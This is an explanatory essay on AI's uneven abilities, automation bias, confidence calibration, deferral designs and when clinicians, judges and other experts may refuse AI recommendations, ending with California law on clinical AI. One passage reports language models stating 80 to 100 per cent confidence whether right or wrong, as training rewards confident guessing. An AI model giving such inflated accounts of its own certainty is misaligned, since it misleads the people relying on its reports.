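AI systems can fail at easy tasks while succeeding at very hard ones, so their limits are difficult to judge the way people tend to judge a colleague's, by how hard a task is. If an accountant can value a company, nobody checks her addition. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI models have reached gold-medal level at the finals of a world programming contest and helped make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about how fluids move. Yet the same models sometimes fail at tasks almost anyone can do. For example, models from several companies gave the wrong answer when the exam showed them a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of those in front had no steam rising from them.

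Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call this uneven ability "jagged" and propose that developers measure a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses. A profile would help an organisation more than a single score. But it would show performance on somebody else's test tasks, so the organisation would still have to find out how well the model handles the organisation's own work.

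### Consultants and a task chosen to defeat the AI

The idea of a jagged frontier comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). Each consultant first did a task unaided. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting it. GPT-4 was the most capable model available at the time.

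About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as dividing up the market and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more of the tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and received marks about 32 per cent higher.

The other half advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders held details that changed the answer. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed those details, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

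Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5 per cent chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 per cent of those using GPT-4 and only 60 per cent of those who had both GPT-4 and the training. The training may have made people trust the model more, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations clearer and more persuasive even when the recommendations were wrong, so a manager could not have relied on weak arguments to identify weak reports.

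The experiment had only one task of this kind, and the researchers adjusted it over several rounds of testing to make sure GPT-4 would struggle. The experiment is therefore evidence that such tasks existed in ordinary consulting, but not of how common they were. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing that the task wasn't easy to design because the AI was surprisingly capable.

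An expert's knowledge of a tool's weaknesses goes out of date. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Mollick observes that AI has become able to do very hard mathematics since 2023, while relatively simple visual puzzles remained a weakness. A current model might well catch the clue in the interviews from the 2023 task, though nobody seems to have published a rerun. Someone who learned in 2023 that chatbots are bad at mathematics, and still checks every calculation, may be spending her time on the wrong part of the output.

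### How often a capable system fails

*Humanity's First Exam* separates capability, how good a system's output is when it works, from reliability, how often it works. It tested 18 models on 544 questions, arranged in groups of four closely related ones. The best five models were capable of answering every question, reaching 100 per cent when one success in several attempts was enough, but they did not do so reliably. They answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly on a single try, and averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions.

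Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that fails at random 3 per cent of the time will get four questions in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). A user who tries a tool once and likes the answer has seen only how it performs on a single try, while an organisation that runs thousands of cases will encounter the failures.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less on those questions than on text. An engineering firm that has a general-purpose model read its drawings therefore has reason to be more careful than a firm that gives the model only text. The results are weaker evidence about specialised medical software, which the exam did not test.

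The exam exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary work, because it consists of questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, selected for failures that would look absurd. An expert can still easily copy the method by putting the same question to a tool several times in slightly different words. If the answers conflict, she cannot rely on any one of them, though answers that agree may still repeat the same mistake.

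### Trusting too much and too little

Experts sometimes trust AI too little and sometimes too much. The second error, known as automation bias, can be severe. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Wrong suggestions cut their accuracy from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but wrong suggestions still reduced their accuracy.

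Better tools can make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), which Margondai and colleagues also summarise, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI systems of different quality to help them assess CVs. Recruiters with the better system read the CVs less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one. Rather than buy worse tools, organisations could plant errors, like those airports use to test screeners, which would give people with a good tool a reason to keep reading.

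People also judge accuracy by unreliable signs. Mitchell and colleagues report that users of language models take fluent writing or citations as evidence that an answer is right. Experienced programmers sometimes assume that code is correct because it passes its automated tests. Experts seem especially likely to rely too much on AI just outside their own field. For example, an experienced programmer who uses it to write in an unfamiliar language can follow the code but doesn't know the language well enough to spot the errors.

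Other experts give AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues showed radiologists an AI system's predictions, and on average the radiologists did no better. Margondai and colleagues explain that the radiologists underweighted the predictions and also treated them as independent of their own judgement. But a radiologist and an AI system can both misread the same shadow on an X-ray, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Singh and colleagues add that contextual information did improve the radiologists' performance.

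According to *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a single visible mistake can put people off an accurate system altogether. AI's uneven ability across tasks probably makes this worse, because failing at something trivial looks damning. A model that miscounts mugs may still be excellent at summarising court decisions. Its failure should matter to a lawyer only if the failed task resembles her own.

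Experience with a tool does not always correct these errors. Singh and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by de Véricourt and Gürkan (2026), which shows how people's checking habits can stop them from learning whether a machine is better than they are. For example, a doctor who dismisses an AI system's warning and so orders no biopsy may never find out that the warning was right. People can also misjudge how a tool affects their own work. In a 2025 trial that Margondai and colleagues describe, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Those tools are now old, but the programmers' mistake is a reason not to rely on impressions of a tool's effect.

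### When people and AI do worse together

A person and an AI system together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. If experts always knew which to trust, the pair would do at least as well. Margondai and colleagues report the results of a meta-analysis in which Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments. The pairs outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.23.

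People working with AI did better than people alone when the people were the stronger partner (an effect size of 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (an effect size of −0.54). Most of the experiments used simple systems that predate today's language models, and their results varied enormously, so these effect sizes may not apply to current tools.

One trial with a language model suggests the same. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave doctors difficult diagnostic cases. Margondai and colleagues report that doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors could not tell that they would have done better to follow the model more, just as the consultants with the brand case could not tell that they would have done better to ignore it.

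As AI systems improve, more work will resemble the doctors' case, and unnecessary overrides will do more harm. An expert therefore needs specific reasons to distrust an output. An expert who distrusted every output would catch some errors but also replace many good answers with worse ones.

### Four checks for an edge case

Four checks can supply such reasons. They are inferences from the evidence above and still need testing as a set. In an invented example, a hospital's AI system marks a mammogram as normal. The patient is 38 and has told the nurse that one breast has changed shape. The hospital replaced its X-ray machine last week.

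The radiologist first compares the patient with the people the tool was tested on. If the tests covered women aged 50 to 70, this patient is outside the reliable range, however good the average score. The hospital should give its staff a short record of the ages, equipment and kinds of case in the tests, with the number of each, because good results on a small number of cases offer little reassurance. If the tests included 30 women like her and the tool made no mistakes on them, its true error rate for such women could still be almost 10 per cent, because a tool that bad would get 30 cases in a row right about one time in 20. As a rule of thumb, after *n* cases without an error, the error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ *n*.

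Next she lists the facts missing from the tool's input. The change in shape is in the nurse's notes but not in the image, so the tool's result of "normal" does not account for it. A tool can also receive a fact and fail to use it, as GPT-4 did with the interviews. With a language model, an expert can test for this by removing the fact and running the question again. If the answer stays the same when the fact ought to matter, the model probably did not use it.

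She then looks for an independent source. Ultrasound uses a different physical method and may show what the X-ray does not. A second AI system reading the same mammogram is a much weaker check. *CogGym* (2026), which compares AI models with people on cognitive science experiments, found that two leading models from different companies tended to succeed and fail at matching human responses on the same experiments. Matching human responses is not the same as being right, but the finding is a reason not to treat a second model as an independent opinion. Disagreement between two models is still a useful warning.

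Finally, she asks what has changed recently in the tool or the work. The new X-ray machine may produce images unlike those in the tests. For a lawyer, the change might be an amendment to a statute that the AI tool does not yet include. It might also be a software update. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Mollick's advice to keep an "impossibility list" of things a model cannot yet do, and to try them again after each update. An organisation should also list things the tool does well and retest those, in case an update has made one of them worse. Gradual or silent failures are unlikely to show in any single case, so routine tests across many cases are better at finding them.

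Any of these checks can give the radiologist a reason to investigate further, but none shows that her own answer is right. What she may do about her doubts is a separate decision. In this example, three of the checks raise a concern without using the image, and the change in shape would justify more tests even if the software were perfect.

Nobody has time to run all four checks on every case. Software can handle much of the first and last by comparing the patient's age, the equipment and the software version with the record of the tests. The hospital has to set the resulting alerts carefully, since Ahmed and colleagues warn that people stop responding when there are too many. Some edge cases will pass all four checks because nothing about them looks unusual. The best remaining protection for those is for the expert to form her own judgement before she sees the tool's.

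### Systems that abstain or defer

Some systems are designed to recognise edge cases themselves. A system abstains when it declines to answer, and defers when it passes the case to a person. Singh and colleagues give the example of Waymo's driverless cars, which call a remote specialist for guidance when the road ahead is ambiguous.

The usual method is to have the system answer only when its confidence score is above a set threshold, and otherwise defer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it receives 1,000 cases. Its score is above the threshold for 800 of them, and it gets 98 per cent of those right, which leaves 16 errors. If it answered the other 200, it would be right only 70 per cent of the time and make 60 errors.

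| Who decides the 200 uncertain cases | Share correct | Errors on these cases | Errors in all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | 70% | 60 | 76 |
| Experts in practice | 85% | 30 | 46 |
| Experts out of practice | 65% | 70 | 86 |

Deferral helps only if the experts are better than the system on the cases it sends them. If they have lost enough skill, the organisation would make fewer mistakes by accepting the system's answers. Deferral also doesn't catch the 16 confident errors, because no person sees them. A higher threshold would catch some of these but send the experts more work.

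A more advanced design predicts, for each case, whether the system or the expert is more likely to be right. These predictions can become outdated if experts lose skill. A system that learned from doctors in regular practice may keep deferring to the same doctors years later, or to their successors, even when they are now less accurate than the system on these cases.

### What a confidence score means

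A score of 90 per cent should mean that about 90 per cent of the answers with that score are right. Developers call a system with this property calibrated. The score describes a group of cases, and it holds only for a population like the one in which the developers checked it.

For example, suppose a tool is tested on a group of patients, half of whom have a disease. It flags 90 per cent of the sick and 10 per cent of the healthy, so 90 per cent of the patients it flags are sick. A hospital then uses it to screen a population in which only 20 patients in 1,000 have the disease. The tool flags 18 of those 20, but also 98 of the 980 healthy patients, so only about 16 per cent of the flagged patients are sick. The tool's error rates haven't changed, but anyone who still reads a flag as 90 per cent certain will greatly overestimate the chance that a flagged patient is sick.

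Unfamiliar inputs can cause a different kind of failure. Many image classifiers divide 100 per cent among a fixed list of possible answers. If the list contains only "pneumonia" and "healthy", the classifier has to assign one of those labels to an X-ray showing a rare tumour, and it may do so with a high score. The score measures only how likely each answer is relative to the others on the list, so it doesn't account for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

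Language models can also state their confidence in words, but those statements are part of the generated text and may have little to do with accuracy. Margondai and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which models mostly claimed to be 80 to 100 per cent sure whether or not they were right. They also cite an explanation by Kalai and colleagues (2025), who argue that training and testing reward confident guesses over abstention. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know", a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns none. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 50 per cent likely to be right. Newer models may be better calibrated, so an organisation should check the stated confidence on cases from its own work where the answer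 is known.

Some systems have a separate check that compares each new input with the training data and defers to an expert if the input looks too different. This can work well for a scan from an unfamiliar machine. It is much less useful for a legal question whose correct answer changed last week, because the question looks just like thousands of earlier ones. Only someone who knows about the new law would see the problem.

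### The unaided skills the checks require

Each of the four checks depends on knowledge that an expert can lose.

| Check | What a radiologist must be able to do | What a lawyer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the tested population | Recognise an unusual patient or image | Recognise an unusual set of facts |
| List what the tool cannot see | Question the patient and judge which symptoms matter | Question the client and judge which facts matter |
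| Find an independent source | Choose and interpret another kind of examination | Read the statute or decision herself |
| Look for recent changes | Notice when images look different from before | Follow new legislation and rulings |

The first skill, noticing that a case is unusual, is the easiest to neglect. It requires an expert to know what ordinary cases look like, but she will stop seeing them if the system defers only difficult cases to her. A hospital that uses deferral should therefore include some routine cases in her work.

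Experts also need to know the limits of their own expertise, but Ahmed and colleagues note that people struggle to assess these, which makes it hard to decide when to delegate. Testing experts without the tool can help if the organisation reports their results by type of case, alongside the tool's. A radiologist who finds 85 per cent of cancers in dense breast tissue, where the tool finds 70, has good reason to press her doubts when she disagrees with the tool about such a scan. If the figures were reversed, she should look for independent evidence before trusting her own reading.

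The checks do not require her to do everything the tool does. A lawyer, for example, can follow new legislation and question a client well without being fast at database searches. An organisation that can preserve only a few skills should prioritise those in the table, because experts who lack them may not realise that they need the others.

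## Deciding when an expert may refuse

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia. As she understood the hospital's rules, she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was mistaken. Although drawing blood could expose the patient to infection and add to his costs, she followed the protocol and drew it, and the test was negative.

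*Nurses vs. AI*, Becker's Hospital Review's summary of the Wall Street Journal's report of the case, also gives the hospital's side. UC Davis said it recommended the protocol but did not require it, and that nurses face no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care". The hospital said a nurse with strong doubts should use her own judgement and contact the doctor.

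The negative test does not prove that Beebe should have skipped it. Sepsis can kill quickly, so a blood test may be worth doing even if nine in ten come back negative. The bigger problem is that Beebe, an experienced nurse, and her hospital disagreed about whether she was free to refuse. Other nurses report similar limits. In a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United, 24 per cent said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those, 17 per cent could override the system, 31 per cent could not, and 34 per cent needed permission to do so. The union campaigns on this issue, so its members' answers may not be typical.

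### One output, one case or a whole class of cases

The smallest refusal is to override a single output. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, did this. A sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the nurse in charge told Hart to start intravenous fluids. He refused because he had noticed a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he feared the fluid would end up in her lungs. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

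An expert can also choose not to use the system for a case. A radiologist might do this for a patient who has had part of a lung removed, if the tool was tested only on people with whole lungs. This goes further than an override because she never sees an output that might have corrected her. To limit that loss, the hospital could run the tool without showing her its answer, then store the answer so that someone can compare it with hers later.

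The broadest refusal is to stop using a system for a class of cases. UC Davis did this with BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked the vital signs of patients on its bone marrow transplant unit. Beebe, who worked on the unit, found the alerts frequent and vague. After a pilot of about a year, the hospital dropped the device, saying it offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. A decision like this affects every colleague and many patients, so one nurse should be able to request it but not impose it, and it needs evidence from many cases.

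### Reliability, conscience and jobs

Hart refused because he thought the recommended treatment would harm his patient. His objection was about reliability, so medical evidence can support or refute it. A doctor might instead refuse on grounds of conscience to use a system that ranks patients for a scarce treatment by how much they will cost. Showing her that the cost estimates are accurate would not answer her objection.

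Some experts refuse a tool's recommendation because of the purpose of the decision, though they may seem to doubt the tool's accuracy. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. They note that judges may also weigh other matters, such as deterrence and retribution. A judge who departs from the tool's recommendation may therefore still accept its prediction, and it would be a mistake to count her decision as a wrong prediction about the defendant.

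Experts might also refuse AI to protect their jobs, and this motive is hard to separate from their others. In Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*, union representatives talk about patient safety, protecting nurses' skills and work that nobody should automate. Workers are entitled to bargain over all of these, but a threat to their jobs does not justify withholding a good diagnosis from a patient.

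It helps to ask the expert whether she would still refuse if good evidence showed that the system was right more often than she is on such cases. If she would not, her objection is about reliability, and the organisation should check whether she is right. If she would, her objection rests on something else, such as conscience or fear for jobs. A conscientious objector can hand the case to a colleague, as long as the patient or client still gets the service, and a dispute about jobs should be handled in negotiations. Motives can be mixed, and a nurse who fears for her job may still be right about the dialysis catheter.

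### Facts the system lacks

The best argument for respecting an expert's refusal is that experts often have information the system lacks. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, told Scientific American that medical models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out how patients walk or answer questions.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express this as two functions. The system's prediction is *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for the recorded facts. The expert's is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* stands for facts the system never receives, such as a defendant's gang tattoo, and *ε* for noise, such as fatigue or an irrelevant impression. Refusal improves a decision when the expert gains more from *U* than she loses from noise and from using *X* less consistently than the system does.

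Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in one American city, where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better. Most of the judges' overrides were no better than random.

*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, compares misconduct among the defendants each judge released with the misconduct expected if the algorithm had chosen the same share of defendants to release. Actual misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher on average. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 per cent of those to detain high-risk ones.

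The better judges considered facts the algorithm did not use, such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges reacted to irrelevant information. After hearing that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released fewer people over the following work periods. The two groups had similar years of experience, so an organisation cannot rely on seniority to decide whose refusals to trust.

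Medical studies also find many mistaken refusals. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnose 100 images alone and then, three months later, with an AI system that was right on 95 of them. The first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 readings. In these readings, clinicians were right 95.9 per cent of the time when they then accepted the AI's answer and 31.7 per cent of the time when they rejected it. Professors were right after 11 of their 26 rejections and junior residents after 8 of 48. But the clinicians saw only the images the AI had analysed, so they had no extra facts to draw on. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that examiners assessing Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, disregarded correct AI advice and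 reached a wrong diagnosis in 16 per cent of cases.

Doctors have more information in real consultations, and the results are less one-sided. In a comparison of about 460 virtual urgent-care visits, summarised by epocrates, graders preferred the AI's recommendation in 20.8 per cent of visits and the physician's in 11.3 per cent, and rated the two equal in the rest.

Experts also fail to refuse when they should. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of African primary care, found potentially harmful advice in 115 AI responses (7.8 per cent). Clinicians adopted the advice fully in 25 of these cases and partly in 42. They did not act on the other 48, so a system that forced them to comply would have put more patients at risk.

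Experts who make the same error as an AI would sometimes have made it without the AI's advice, though. In simulated consultations described in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who could see a wrong AI suggestion gave a first diagnosis that matched it in 29 of 51 cases. Physicians who could not see the suggestions made the same error as the AI in 19 of 47. The difference could be due to chance, and some of these cases were probably misleading for everyone.

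### When the system is far ahead

Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, makes mistaken refusals look even more harmful. The researchers used simulated patients, a method introduced in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). The doctor or system starts with a short description of the complaint, asks questions and orders tests, and then commits to a diagnosis.

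Microsoft's diagnostic system was right 83.2 per cent of the time on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1 per cent for generalist physicians, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3 and 46.8 per cent. The physicians could consult reference materials. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5, a general-purpose model, scored 78.9 per cent on the hard cases with only a short prompt. Most of the advantage therefore did not depend on Microsoft's design.

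A generalist who replaced the system's answers with her own on 100 such cases would expect to get about 47 more diagnoses wrong. So a case's difficulty is a poor reason to refuse the system's answer, and may be a reason to follow it.

The study is weaker evidence against refusal by someone like Hart. In the simulation, the doctor and the system both learn about the case only by asking, so the doctor cannot notice a catheter while examining the patient. UA.News also notes that specialists or teams usually handle cases this complex, whereas the study's physicians worked alone. The study compared doctors with the system but did not test whether doctors who saw the system's answer could tell when to reject it. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital that should be more informative, because it will compare the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions about real patients.

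### Exposing faults

Refusals can also reveal that a system is broken. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, doctors who overrode an automatic alert could type a reason. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, investigated whether those comments could identify malfunctioning alerts. Reading such comments had already exposed five faults. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a fault that overrides might reveal, in which an alert asked nurses to arrange a suicide assessment after they had completed it.

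A manager could reasonably ask staff to follow a faulty output and report the fault when following it does little harm, as with a redundant reminder. That would not have worked in Hart's case, because a later complaint could not have undone any harm from the fluids.

### Responsibility and delay

Someone who answers for a decision should have the power to change it. In 2026, the American Nurses Association named unclear accountability among the main risks of AI in nursing. If a hospital disciplines a nurse for harm caused by a protocol she could not refuse, it blames her for its own decision. The hospital can fix this by letting her refuse, or by making the protocol compulsory and accepting responsibility for the results.

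The formal power to refuse a recommendation may not be enough, because following it can protect an expert from blame. Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright attributes this to judges bearing less of the blame for a defendant's reoffending if they followed the algorithm.

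The objection to refusal is that it takes time. The American Medical Association reports that when clinicians confirmed a sepsis system's alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order fell by nearly two hours, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. Some of this may reflect clearer cases that were easy to confirm. Even so, a nurse who rejects a correct alert and then waits for a doctor could delay treatment by that long. This is a reason to limit how long a refusal can stand unresolved, but not to ban refusal, since Hart's refusal led to the right treatment sooner than compliance would have.

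### Judgement that nobody uses

Experts who may never act on their own judgement have little reason to exercise it. Clinicians warned the Wall Street Journal that people penalised for overriding AI will rely on it more. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, said that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

This argument also serves people who want to protect their jobs, so employers are suspicious of it. Even when experts make it sincerely, it is weaker than the others, because the practice methods described earlier exercise their judgement at less risk to patients. The risk of losing skill is a reason to have experts form their own view of each case, but they need another reason to act on that view when the system disagrees.

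### When refusal reduces errors

Whether refusal does more good than harm depends on how well experts choose when to refuse. In an invented example, a system handles 1,000 cases, 30 of them outside its reliable range. The expert is right on 80 per cent of those 30 cases and the system on 50 per cent. On the other 970, the expert is right on 88 per cent and the system on 96 per cent.

She recognises 21 of the 30 unusual cases and refuses the system's output, which avoids 21 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 6.3 errors. She also refuses by mistake in 5 per cent of the 970 ordinary cases, which adds 48.5 × (0.96 − 0.88) = 3.9 errors. Her refusals therefore prevent about 2.4 errors overall. They would cause more errors than they prevent if she refused in more than 8.1 per cent of ordinary cases (6.3 ÷ (970 × 0.08)).

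If deskilling cuts her accuracy on the unusual cases from 80 to 60 per cent, the same 21 refusals avoid only 2.1 errors, while the mistaken refusals still add 3.9.

| Policy | Errors in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Always follow the system | 53.8 |
| Expert in practice refuses as described | 51.4 |
| Expert out of practice refuses as described | 55.6 |
| Expert in practice never uses the system | 122.4 |

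When the expert is in practice, her refusals prevent more errors than they cause, even though only 30 per cent of them fall on unusual cases and the other 70 per cent are mistaken. A well-chosen refusal avoids almost four times as many errors as a mistaken one adds, so she breaks even when about 21 per cent of her refusals fall on unusual cases. Once she is out of practice, she needs about 44 per cent to break even, so at 30 per cent her refusals cause more errors than they prevent.

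Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful. If an error on an unusual case did more than about 1.85 times as much harm as one on an ordinary case, even the out-of-practice expert's refusals would be worthwhile. But deskilling could also lower her accuracy on ordinary cases, which would make each mistaken refusal more harmful.

### A procedure for refusing

An organisation can improve these numbers by setting out how experts should refuse. Nobody seems to have tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step addresses a problem shown in the evidence above.

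The expert should first give her reasons for refusing. She can name a fact that the system lacks or has misused, or explain why the case falls outside the range where the system is reliable. A hunch also deserves some weight. Concern, a system built by researchers at Columbia University, predicts deterioration from how often nurses check a patient and from notes such as "seems off". In early results, it warned of deterioration five to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods, according to Becker's Hospital Review. This suggests that a nurse's unease is good evidence that a patient needs more attention. The result gives much less support to a hunch that a patient needs less attention, so a hunch should be enough to order an extra check but not to skip one.

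She then writes down her reason in one sentence, before anyone knows the outcome. Hart might have written "Dialysis patient, fluids may flood lungs". This takes seconds, and a reviewer learns far more from it than from a menu option such as "clinical judgement".

Until the disagreement is resolved, the safe default is whichever action would do least harm if it turned out to be wrong. This may be neither following the system's recommendation nor doing nothing. Hart's patient needed something done about her blood pressure, so the default would have been to withhold the fluids, monitor her continuously and call a doctor at once. For Beebe's patient, drawing blood was probably safer than waiting a long time.

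The next step is a second opinion from a colleague, who should examine the case before learning what the expert or the system concluded, since she may otherwise side with one of them. In the invented example, suppose the colleague supports 90 per cent of the well-chosen refusals and half of the mistaken ones, and the expert follows the system whenever the colleague disagrees with the refusal. Refusals would then avoid 5.7 errors and add 1.9, a net gain of 3.7 instead of 2.4. For the expert out of practice, gain and harm would roughly cancel out. This would take about 70 consultations per 1,000 cases, so an organisation might require them only where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse.

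The second opinion needs a deadline, because a nurse at night may not be able to reach a doctor. For example, the hospital could tell her to take the default action if nobody answers within 15 minutes. Hart's case shows that the default must not simply be the system's recommendation.

The steps vary with the size of the refusal. The periods in this table are only illustrations.

| | Overriding one output | Leaving the system out of one case | Stopping its use for a class of cases |
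|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The expert | The expert, after telling a colleague | The head of department, at any expert's request |
| Grounds | A fact about this case | A reason why the case is outside the reliable range | A pattern across several cases |
| When it ends | When the disagreement is resolved | When the case closes | After 30 days, unless a review renews it |

The organisation should also promise not to punish an expert for a good-faith refusal that turns out to be wrong. Good faith means that the expert had a relevant reason, recorded it honestly and followed the default. The promise would not cover someone who invents reasons, or who keeps refusing on grounds that earlier reviews have refuted. It matters most where the law gives little protection to experts who refuse.

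Finally, someone has to review the outcomes, considering both what later tests or events revealed and whether the decision was sensible given what the expert knew. Beebe's negative test would be weak evidence by itself. One person refuses too rarely to show reliably how often they are right, so the department should pool results by type of case. If nurses are usually right to reject sepsis alerts for dialysis patients, the department can correct the alerts for that group or stop using them.

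Reviewers should also sample cases in which experts followed the system. Otherwise experts have to explain themselves only when they refuse, which makes following the safer choice for them. A trial in 16 Kenyan clinics shows how much such a review might uncover. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, had experts assess 1,000 cases in which GPT-4o had raised a serious alert. These assessors rated about 92 per cent of its advice appropriate or mostly so, but judged 716 of the clinicians' responses unjustified. Clinicians had rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the unjustified responses they had followed some or all of it. The assessors may have lacked facts that the clinicians saw in the room. The AI made no significant difference to the rate of treatment failure.

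### How the procedure fails

If refusal carries a penalty, few people may refuse, and managers may conclude that the system works well. Informal penalties, such as an extra form, a sarcastic supervisor or a long wait for a doctor's approval, can have the same effect as formal ones. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. A low refusal rate is therefore no evidence that the accepted outputs were sound. An organisation can test whether its experts catch errors by planting a few wrong outputs in archived cases and counting how many they reject.

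Refusal can also become automatic. Doctors override more than 90 per cent of the drug-allergy warnings from current systems, according to the review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. Many of these warnings are irrelevant, but doctors who dismiss warnings all day stop noticing the ones that matter. In an older American study, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged that 158 of 496 overrides of drug-interaction warnings were inappropriate, including some that raised the risk of seizures or dangerously low blood pressure.

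Requiring a reason does not prevent this. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7 per cent of them, and of the 13,461 reasons they typed, 68 per cent were nonsense such as "CCCC". A hospital with this problem should first remove the useless alerts. It can then require written reasons and second opinions only for the few that remain, which staff will have time to think about.

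The last failure is to collect reasons that nobody reads. The five faults at Partners HealthCare came to light only because a student researcher reviewing overrides happened to notice the comments in which doctors had explained what was wrong, according to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*. Without review, experts also never learn which of their refusals were mistaken, and the weaker judges in the bail study could go on overriding the algorithm as confidently as the better ones. Old refusals can also do harm, because a department that stopped using a tool for one group of patients may still be working without it years later, even though an update has fixed the fault.

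## What laws and contracts say about refusal

An expert who refuses to follow an AI system may need more than her employer's promise not to punish her. If a system wrongly warns a nurse that her patient has sepsis, the legal questions include whether the hospital must leave the decision to her, whether it may discipline her for overriding the warning, and who pays if she follows it and the treatment harms the patient. A law can settle one of these questions and leave the others open, as happened in California on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill on clinical AI, AB 1979, and vetoed another, AB 2575.

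### A duty to leave room for judgement

From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1979 will require hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed professional's ability to exercise independent judgement when an AI system informs a patient's care (Sheppard, *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy*, 2026). They may not let AI independently perform a clinical function that requires a licence, or use it to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. Trainees may still use AI tools under supervision, and the law exempts appointment reminders and similar tasks.

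The bill was originally stricter. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the April version describes a duty to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output, and that a professional exercised independent judgement before approving one. By July, according to the Board's later analysis, the bill required only reasonable steps to preserve the professional's ability to exercise that judgement. If a nurse accepted every alert without reading it, her hospital would have breached the April version, but it may comply with the final one as long as she was free to disagree.

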